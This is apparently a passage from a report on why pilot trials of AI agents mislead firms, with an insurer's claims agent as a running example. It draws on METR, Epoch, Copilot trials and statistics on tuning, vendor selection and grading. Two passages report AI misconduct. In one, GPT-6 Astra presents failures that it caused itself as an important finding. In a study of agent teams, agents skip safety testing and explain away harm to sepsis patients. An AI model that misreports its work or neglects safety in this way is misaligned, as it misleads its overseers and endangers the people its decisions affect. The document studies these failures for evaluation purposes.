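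Running pilots in several departments won't necessarily solve the problem, because averaging over many sites removes only differences that are unrelated to how the sites came to take part. For this reason, ten sites and half a million households were not enough for Opower. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would give an unbiased forecast for the whole country, since the participating utilities also differ from the rest in ways that the data don't record. The insurer's adjustment for simple, medium and hard claims has the same limitation.

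The insurer can learn little about its own gap from the size of Opower's. Allcott measured savings against a control group, whereas the insurer is measuring a success rate. Opower's letters were also almost the same everywhere, while an agent needs different data connections and instructions in each department, so its results can vary more.

Trial results can depend on the skill of the people involved, as an example from medicine shows. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to treat hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites a later study that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. An agent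 that works well with the insurer's keenest team could similarly do worse with people who give it vague instructions or don't notice when it is stuck.

### How much AI results depend on the task

Even the strongest current agents can do much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A company that piloted the agents on monitoring and then gave them serving code would see their success rate fall by more than two thirds.

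Changes in the task mix also make progress harder to measure. The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents, so the rise may not reflect improvement alone. For example, if an agent succeeds on 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% when the first kind grows from 10% to 40% of the work, even though the agent is no better at either kind.

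Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

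In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Testing GPT-6 Astra in a pilot of well-specified coding tasks would not have exposed this weakness.

A pilot's result also depends on how the firm counts success. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. A firm that gave partial credit could report 65%, while one that counted only finished work would report 0%.

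A model that scores well on public benchmarks may still do poorly on a particular organization's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November round met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organization, and the same models might do better or worse elsewhere, so another firm would have to test them on its own work.

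### When workers choose the tasks

A trial can lose its most informative cases even if researchers assign the conditions at random. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem when it followed up a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. In the new study, which began in August 2025, 57 developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

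METR (2026) reports that many developers did not want to work without AI, and that 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the study because they might have had to do them unaided. One said he avoided problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers refused to join, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Some of those who did join were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

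The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because AI is likely to help most with the missing developers and the tasks that developers kept back. Random assignment made the comparison fair only for the tasks they submitted.

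*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much this matters by reweighting the results across kinds of task and developer. The reweighted speedup is about 20%, compared with about 6% in the study overall. The author deliberately chose values that favour a high result, so the calculation only shows how large the bias could have been.

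METR was also unsure how long tasks had taken, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Others chose different kinds of work when they could use AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the time saved did not always match the gain in value.

METR is therefore considering other designs. More people might follow the rules if experiments were shorter and more intensive and paid more. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from holding work back, but the result would then depend on which task the researchers chose. METR could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of those who rely on AI would be discouraged from taking part, and the measured effect would be less precise.

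The missing tasks made AI look less useful in METR's study, but letting people choose the tasks can make it look more useful in an ordinary pilot. If the insurer's staff decide which claims to pass to the agent, they may send it the routine ones and keep the awkward ones, because no claim will be randomly assigned to be handled without it.

### When the pilot is harder than the work

Some firms start with their hardest problem, perhaps because a department has a backlog that nobody has been able to clear, or because a sceptical manager wants to see the agent do something difficult before spending money on it. Suppose the insurer had tested the agent on 20 simple claims, 60 medium ones and 120 hard ones. At the success rates in the original pilot, the agent would have got about 144 of the 200 right, or 72%. The insurer would probably have dropped the agent and given up the $169,000 a year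 it could earn from simple claims, and its later work would not have revealed the mistake.

Looking at the simple claims separately would not have shown that the agent was worth using on them. Even if it had handled all 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would have started at 84%, well below the break-even rate of 92%.

A test set can also become harder over time as its owner removes tasks that AI can already do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. The remaining tasks are a better measure of what AI can't yet do, but the average score on them understates how much of Epoch's work an agent could take over. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch has partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

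Easy cases can also understate a tool's value because they leave less to gain. The calculation for the insurer assumed that every correct decision saves $8 of staff time, but a hard claim takes longer to handle, so a correct decision on one might save $60. At a success rate of 60%, the agent would then lose less than a dollar per hard claim on average, instead of $32. The insurer would gain about $81,000 a year by giving the agent all 50,000 claims, where the earlier calculation showed a loss of $231,000, but it would still earn more by limiting the agent to simple claims.

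Willing partners may also have less to gain than others. Allcott points out that an organization keen to test a new programme may already run several good ones, which leaves less for the new one to improve. He found that microfinance lenders in randomized trials have features that suggest fewer defaults than at other lenders, so a measure that reduces defaults might work better outside the trials. Similarly, an agent could add almost nothing in an insurer's most modern department, where ordinary software already settles simple claims, but would save a lot of work in a department that still does everything by hand.

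## What changes after the pilot: enthusiasm, supervision and the system itself

Even if the insurer tests its agent on a fair sample of the year's claims, the results can change after the pilot. During the few weeks of the pilot, staff are curious about the agent, someone checks every decision, and the engineers leave the configuration alone. Over the following year, the curiosity fades, the checks become lighter, and the vendor replaces the model.

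### Novelty, observation and practice

A novelty effect is a temporary change in how people behave because something is new to them. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people who repeatedly used a navigation robot, reviews earlier research on large displays, virtual-reality lessons and similar technologies. People often used the technologies most eagerly just after they were introduced or modified, then settled into a routine, so a short pilot may end before that routine forms.

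Some of the benefit can last after the novelty fades. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tested AI-based video self-modelling, in which people watch a version of themselves exercising well. Over a month, participants' motivation rose and then levelled off, but they still performed better than a control group. Measuring only the first week would have overstated the effect.

People may also behave differently because they know they are being watched. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting and other working conditions in the 1920s and early 1930s. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the lighting data and reported in 2011 that it didn't match the popular account, in which output rose whatever the researchers did, even when they dimmed the lights. They did see hints of a subtler response.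 Output rose in another Hawthorne experiment, on five women who assembled relays, but the researchers also changed the pay scheme and replaced two of the women, so attention alone can't explain the rise. Observation may well affect how people work, but the original studies are a poor guide to how much.

A small change in staff behaviour could remove most of the insurer's expected gain. Suppose that during the pilot staff attach every document to each claim because they know their manager will look at the results. After the pilot, they leave a document out of one claim in ten, and the agent gets only 70% of those claims right. Its overall success rate falls from 95% to 92.5%, and the expected gain falls from $150,000 a year to $25,000.

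Practice, by contrast, can make early results understate what the agent will achieve, because staff learn over time which claims to send to it and how to word their instructions. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used its Claude models for longer attempt more valuable tasks and get a successful response more often. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, experienced users' success rate was about four percentage points higher than newcomers', after adjusting for task, model, type of use and country. Claude itself classified each conversation as successful or not, based on the transcript.

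An improvement of four points would more than double the insurer's margin over its break-even rate, but practice may not explain all of it. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the research, lists two other explanations that Anthropic considered. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. The conversations all came from one week in February 2026, and comparing different users within that week can't easily rule out either explanation.

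Pilots also lose participants. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), physicians tried an agentic clinical assistant for five days and rated it in a diary. They made 27 entries on the first day and 20 on the second. A statistical test found no significant change in the ratings over the five days, but it included only the ten physicians who completed all five. If others stopped because the assistant disappointed them, the test could not detect that.

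### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, shows how far users' impressions can be from measured results. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with an average of five years' experience on each. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude models from that time.

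Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the tasks with usable screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Still, 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be a good reason to keep it, but a firm can't conclude from continued use that a tool saves time.

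The developers in Becker and colleagues' study inevitably knew they were in an experiment, and several said this led them to use AI more than was sensible. The slowdown was larger among those who had been experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible, although the data were too sparse to show a clear effect. Being observed may have made the tool look worse in this study.

The researchers also checked whether practice helped. Excluding each developer's first tasks with AI, up to eight, made little difference, and developers did not clearly improve during their first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which could suggest that practice eventually helps. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. When this person's tasks were included,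 the estimated speedup for experienced users fell to roughly zero.

The trial tested early 2025 tools, and current agents are far more capable. The estimates in METR's follow-up had already shifted towards a speedup, but the missing tasks make them very weak evidence of its size.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise partly because people use AI for low-value extras, such as an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs.

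METR gives several reasons for doubting the size of these gains. Its own staff reported the lowest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their time in the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

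Records of output suggest larger gains than the 2025 trial found, but they too need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier.

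### Two government trials of Copilot

Two governments evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarizes text inside office software, over about three months in 2024. The trials are more useful for comparing enthusiasm with other measures than for predicting how much staff will use an agent today, because the tool is older and responded only to requests.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK Department for Business and Trade, covers the department's trial of 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Of the 300 people who completed a diary study, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Users reported small time savings on most kinds of work. The evaluators counted a task as lost time if the user had discarded the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.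 They found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and the colleagues without licences they interviewed had noticed no improvement.

Daily use peaked on 8 October, in the second week, when half of the licence holders used Copilot. The average for working days was 30%. Weekly use hardly fell, from a peak of 68% in mid-October to 67% in the main week of the diary study in November, so the early peak in daily use may not mean that the novelty wore off. The department was also still handing out licences in October, so the early figures come from a changing group.

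Volunteers were no more satisfied than people who received a licence at random, which is evidence against the idea that the volunteers' enthusiasm produced the good ratings. But only 18% of the diaries came from the random group, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Use declined more clearly at the Australian Treasury. In its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), 218 staff who had applied to take part used Copilot for 14 weeks. The share of survey respondents who used it less than once a week or never rose from 24% to 29%, 38% and then 40% in successive surveys. Among the 100 people who could be matched across the two main surveys, the share who felt negatively about using Copilot at the Treasury rose from zero before the trial to 21% afterwards. The evaluators suspect that people who stopped using Copilot were also less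 likely to answer the surveys, in which case use fell by more than these figures show.

Over the same period, the share of Treasury staff who felt at least fairly competent with Copilot rose from 30% to 48%. About a quarter used it four or more times a week throughout. An average over all participants would have combined people who were giving up with people who were learning. Microsoft told the Treasury that learning to use the product well can take up to 12 weeks, so a four-week pilot could end before either group's usage had settled.

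### When staff check less

During its pilot, the insurer has staff check every decision before it takes effect. If they catch 90% of errors, an agent with a 5% error rate would leave 250 uncaught errors in a year of 50,000 claims. But at 15 minutes a claim, checking everything would take 12,500 hours a year, the work of nearly seven people. If reviewers cost $32 an hour, each check costs the full $8 that a correct decision saves, so the insurer has a strong reason to review less once the pilot looks successful.

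If the agent makes *E* errors, and staff review a random share *r* of its claims and catch a share *c* of the errors in those claims, then *E*(1 − *rc*) errors remain uncaught.

| Share of claims reviewed | Share of errors caught when reviewed | Uncaught errors a year | Claims right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 250 | 99.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 1,000 | 98.0% |
| 20% | 90% | 2,050 | 95.9% |
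| 20% | 60% | 2,200 | 95.6% |

Uncaught errors rise almost ninefold from the first row to the last, although the agent is no worse. At $92 each, the additional 1,950 errors cost about $179,000. An insurer that recorded only the corrected results of its pilot would expect 99.5% of claims to be right and would have no warning of the increase.

Most of the increase comes from reviewing fewer claims, which the insurer chose to do. A fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch is harder to notice, because nobody records the errors they miss. If the insurer kept checking every claim but its reviewers became less attentive, uncaught errors could quadruple while reviewers recorded fewer corrections. A manager might then think the agent was improving.

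Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In an experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images, similar to baggage X-rays, for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If severe failures occur on 1 claim in 1,000, a reviewer who checks 30 claims each working day will see one about every seven weeks.

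Reliance on a machine can have a similar effect. In flight-simulation experiments from 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had other tasks to do noticed fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Neither experiment involved AI agents, so the exact figures don't carry over. But a claims handler who reviews an agent's decisions between phone calls is in much the same position as those volunteers.

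Evidence from people who use language models is less direct. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they had. People may come to think more highly of a tool through using it, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes. The Department for Business and Trade found that checks on Copilot's output varied between staff and between types of task, even though users had seen it make things up.

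Reviewers may also receive more work than they can handle. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data up to May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Individual developers had kept their gains in output, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The figures come from a vendor and have no control group, so AI may not have caused all of the growth, but they are consistent with agents producing work faster than people can check it.

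Some problems take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. It estimated that adoption raised the number of lines added by a factor of 1.84 and made the code about 9% more complex than in comparable projects. Complex code slows later development, but by the study's estimates, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed, so a project could benefit for a long time. An insurer's agent might cause a similar delayed problem if it writes small mistakes into customer records and later relies on those records to decide other claims.

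### When the agent changes

The configuration that the insurer tested will soon change, possibly during the trial itself. Microsoft updated Copilot throughout the Australian Treasury's 14-week trial, and one routine update put several users on the wrong setting, so they temporarily lost access. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinated the government-wide trial that included the Treasury's, notes that agencies used different versions because new ones came out so often.

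An update can raise an agent's overall success rate and still introduce new errors. Suppose a new model correctly handles 60% of the claims the old one got wrong but fails on 1% of those the old one got right. The success rate rises from 95% to about 97%, and the number of errors falls from 2,500 a year to 1,475. But 475 of these errors are on claims the old model handled correctly, and reviewers who have learned where the agent usually fails may not look for them there.

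New data connections are riskier than they seem. In the earlier tests by Raj and colleagues, one agent's success rate fell to almost zero when it had to write its tool calls in a different format. A failure that large would be obvious within an hour, but a fault that still produces plausible payments could go unnoticed for much longer.

In full use, the insurer's agent handles about 200 claims every working day, as many as in the entire pilot. Suppose a new connection to the policy database makes the agent ignore the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, on 2% of claims. It then makes four wrong payments a day. The amounts look reasonable, so a reviewer notices the mistake only 5% of the time. If staff check a fifth of claims, each wrong payment has a 1% chance of being caught. On average, the agent makes 100 wrong payments over about five weeks by the time someone catches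 one. Checking every claim would shorten this to about a week.

A repeated fault is easier to correct than scattered human mistakes. Once the insurer understands it, staff can search for every claim with the same feature and correct them all, provided that the agent's records are good enough. Recovering overpaid money from customers may be harder.

### From one agent to many

A firm may also replace its agent with a team of agents. The insurer might have one agent read the documents, another value the damage, a third look for fraud and a fourth make the payment. Each could do its job properly while none checks whether the final payment makes sense.

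*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents make the same choices as a single agent built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The instructions set two goals: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

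In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Because treating fewer patients is cheaper, a firm looking only at costs would have preferred the teams.

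Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a pilot of one agent, or even from a pilot of a team doing different work.

To find the cause, the researchers had a language model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. Some treated it as another agent's responsibility, and others explained it away. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting statistically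 for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap less clearly on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only with some models. An insurer that replaces human reviewers with a second agent should not assume that the agent provides the same safeguard. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. But this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

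The researchers built the conflict between safety and cost into these tasks and used only Anthropic's models. Teams may differ less from single agents on ordinary claims, which usually have one right answer. The results are most relevant to decisions where the insurer wants both speed and caution, such as whether to pay a suspicious claim at once or hold it for investigation.

### Two firms that changed course

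Klarna, a Swedish payments company, expanded its use of AI and then partly changed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. The company also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, starting with a pilot.

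Klarna kept the assistant. CX Dive reports that it still handled two-thirds of inquiries, with response times down 82% since launch and 25% fewer repeat issues. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* argues against calling the change a retreat. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

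Siemiatkowski was unhappy with quality, and Klarna hired people while continuing to use AI heavily. Those facts are documented, but it is only an inference that the first month's results misled the company or that the assistant did worse on harder cases. Response times and repeat issues don't settle the question, because a customer who gives up in frustration doesn't count as a repeat issue.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia acted faster. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot that asks callers what they need and passes them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank said the technology had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

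The Finance Sector Union disputed this. It says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant.

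The bank admitted only to a mistake about staffing, and these reports do not say that it withdrew the voice bot, though people often cite the case as a failure of the bot. Both sides' claims about calls could be true. If the bot saved staff 2,000 calls a week while demand rose by 3,000, they would still have had 1,000 more to answer. To know how many staff it needed, the bank had to forecast total demand as well as measure what the bot saved. It announced the cuts within about two months of introducing the bot.

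## How tuning, choosing winners and incentives bias the reported result

Even if the insurer draws its pilot claims at random and keeps working conditions the same afterwards, its reported success rate can still be wrong. People decide which version of the agent to report on, which vendor to pick, when to stop the trial and what counts as correct, and these decisions can bias it.

### Tuning on the pilot claims

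The insurer's agent might at first get 180 of the 200 claims right. Staff read the 20 errors, add instructions to prevent them and run the same claims again. After a few rounds the agent gets 190 right, and the team reports 95%. Some of the new instructions, such as a reminder to subtract the deductible, will help with other claims, but others, such as a note on one garage's odd abbreviations, fit only a single claim. If only four of the ten corrections carry over to new claims, the agent will get about 92% of those right, and the expected gain falls from $150,000 a year to zero.

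The score can rise even if the new instructions do nothing. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of failing each time it attempts any claim. It will fail on about 20 of the 200 claims. If staff rerun only those 20, about 18 will pass by luck, and the insurer will record a 99% success rate.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from tuning carries over to new tasks. A program rewrote a research agent's instructions, and the researchers used 24 tasks to choose the best of seven versions. On those tasks, the agent's score for accurate, well-supported answers rose by 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose by only 0.079.

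The first estimate of the tuning's benefit was too high. The researchers attribute this to choosing the winner on so few tasks, with language models that graded inconsistently. Memorized answers made up nearly half of the winning instructions, but they did not raise the score even on the questions they came from, so they do not seem to explain the overestimate. The tuning was still worthwhile, since results improved on 287 of the 500 new tasks and got worse on 147.

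A small set of tuning cases may also fail to distinguish good instructions from bad ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a prompt each got 16 of 24 examples right, but their success rates on 120 new examples differed by more than eight percentage points. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports that adding mathematical advice raised accuracy on the tuning problems from 60% to 66.7%, but accuracy on other problems fell from 51.1% to 50.2%.

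Instructions that keep getting longer are a warning sign. In *SAGE* (2026), an automatic optimizer kept adding rules for telling similar cases apart until its prompt for one test reached about 12,000 tokens, and that prompt did poorly on new examples. The insurer can avoid reporting an inflated rate by keeping some claims out of tuning and measuring the rate on those.

### Choosing the best of several vendors

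Suppose five vendors each offer an agent that is right on 90% of claims, and the insurer tries each one on a separate random sample of 200. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.12 percentage points, so a score is roughly 90 + 2.12*Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The best score depends on the largest of five such variables. If Φ(x) is the probability that one of them is below *x*, all five are below *x* with probability Φ(x)⁵. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest, 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴, where φ is the normal density. Its mean is

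∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.163

The best of the five vendors will therefore score about 90 + 1.163 × 2.12, or 92.5%, on average.

| Vendors, all with a true rate of 90% | Mean of the largest *Z* | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 93.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 94.0% |

Each of the five vendors has a 14% chance of scoring above the insurer's break-even rate of 92%, and the chance that at least one does is 54%. If a vendor scored 92.5%, the insurer would expect to gain about $25,000 a year, but at the vendor's true rate it would lose $100,000.

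*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analyzed the general problem. The highest estimate is probably due partly to luck, so the chosen option tends to perform worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Rasmusen makes a similar argument about promising new methods.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one needs less luck to win. It averages 0.85 standard errors when three options are equally good. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, and the best option then wins 73% of the time. At two standard errors apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original figures for the two unequal cases were far too low, at 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error.

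Their remedy is Bayesian. The insurer should move each vendor's score *x* towards the average score *m*:

estimate = m + B(x − m), with B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of a score and τ is the standard deviation of the vendors' true success rates. Chance and real differences both spread the scores out, so the variance of the observed scores is about τ² + σ². The insurer can estimate τ² by subtracting σ², which is 4.5 in this example, from the observed variance.

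| | Vendors that barely differ | Vendors that differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| Observed scores (%) | 92.5, 91.5, 90, 89, 87 | 96, 93, 90, 87, 84 |
| Variance of the scores | 4.6 | 22.5 |
| Estimated τ² | 0.1 | 18 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Corrected estimate for the best vendor | 90.1% | 94.8% |

Five scores give only a rough estimate of τ², so the insurer should also use what it knows from earlier trials. The correction changes the forecast, but it can change the ranking only if the vendors handled different numbers of claims. For example, among the widely differing vendors, one that got 48 of 50 claims right (96%) would have a corrected estimate of 93%, while one that got 190 of 200 right (95%) would have 94%.

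*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Moving every estimate towards the average by the same rule brought them 12% closer to the repeat results. A version that moved extreme results less brought the estimates 21% closer, because the simple rule had pulled some real successes down too far.

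Mudd and colleagues point out that the correction is not enough if a firm tests the same thing several times and keeps only the successes. An insurer that ran five pilots of one agent and reported only the best would have to account for the other four.

### Stopping when the numbers look good

A manager who ends a trial as soon as it goes well also biases the result, because she picks a flattering moment to stop. Suppose she checks the results after every 20 claims, up to a maximum of 200, and stops once the agent has been right on at least 95% so far. If the agent's true rate is 90%, there is a 45% chance that it will reach 95% at one of these checks. If she looked only once, after 200 claims, the chance would be 0.8%. Waiting for the first 100 claims before she starts checking reduces the 45% to about 7%. Extending a disappointing trial until the results improve causes the same kind of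 bias.

A firm can reasonably stop a pilot early, as long as it doesn't take the observed success rate at face value. Firms in McCardle's model also stop early, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever made them stop. After 19 correct claims out of 20, the open-minded insurer from the earlier example should estimate a success rate of 90% rather than the observed 95%, and 90% is too low for adoption. A firm that prefers not to use a prior needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

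### Who gains from the result

Vendors often help design the trial, and they want a sale. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that a seller can influence a buyer just by choosing the test, even if the buyer knows exactly how the test works and sees the true result.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an agent is right on 95% of claims, and that otherwise it is right on 89%. The insurer would gain $3 a claim with the better agent and lose $3 with the worse one, so it adopts if it is at least 50% sure it has the better one. A perfect test would lead to adoption a third of the time. The vendor can get its agent adopted more often with a test that the better agent always passes and the worse one passes half the time. Two thirds of agents then pass, and half of those are the better kind, which is just enough for the insurer to adopt.

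The vendor has doubled its chance of a sale without lying. The insurer gains nothing on average, but a perfect test would have been worth $50,000 a year to it.

No vendor can adjust a real trial so finely, but a short trial has a similar effect. If the insurer requires at least 19 correct claims out of 20, it adopts the agent 47% of the time and expects to gain about $3,000 a year. If it requires at least 186 out of 200, it adopts about a third of the time and expects to gain about $42,000, before the cost of testing. A vendor that is unsure of its agent therefore has a reason to suggest the short trial.

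Who pays the tester can matter a great deal, as a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. After the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings, the auditors' reports became much more truthful. A vendor that grades its own pilot has a similar conflict of interest.

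Incentives inside the insurer can bias the result in either direction. The manager who asked for the budget looks better if the pilot succeeds, so she may settle doubtful cases in the agent's favour. Staff who hope the agent will take over their dullest work may also grade it generously. Claims handlers who fear for their jobs may mark the same decisions wrong, and a purchasing department may emphasize the agent's failures so that it can negotiate a lower price. If experienced handlers would disagree about 12 of the agent's 190 correct decisions, a hostile grader could mark all 12 wrong and report 178 correct, or 89%. The insurer would then reject an agent that could earn it $150,000 a year.

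### Graders that pass wrong answers

Graders with no stake in the result make mistakes too. If the agent gets 180 of 200 claims right, and a grader passes all of these and half of the 20 wrong decisions, the insurer will record 190 successes. The 95% in its pilot could therefore come from an agent that was right 90% of the time.

In general, if θ is the true success rate, a grader passes a share *q*₁ of correct decisions and rejects a share *q*₀ of wrong ones, the measured rate is on average

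θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Firms can save labour by having a language model do the grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites evidence that these graders remain inaccurate even after developers improve their instructions or train them to match human judgments.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader's errors can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on how accurate the agent is. In the paper's example, a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates accuracy when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is higher. An agent that is right on 95% of claims would score 87%, and one that is right on 50% would score 60%, so the grader also shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 27.

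Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

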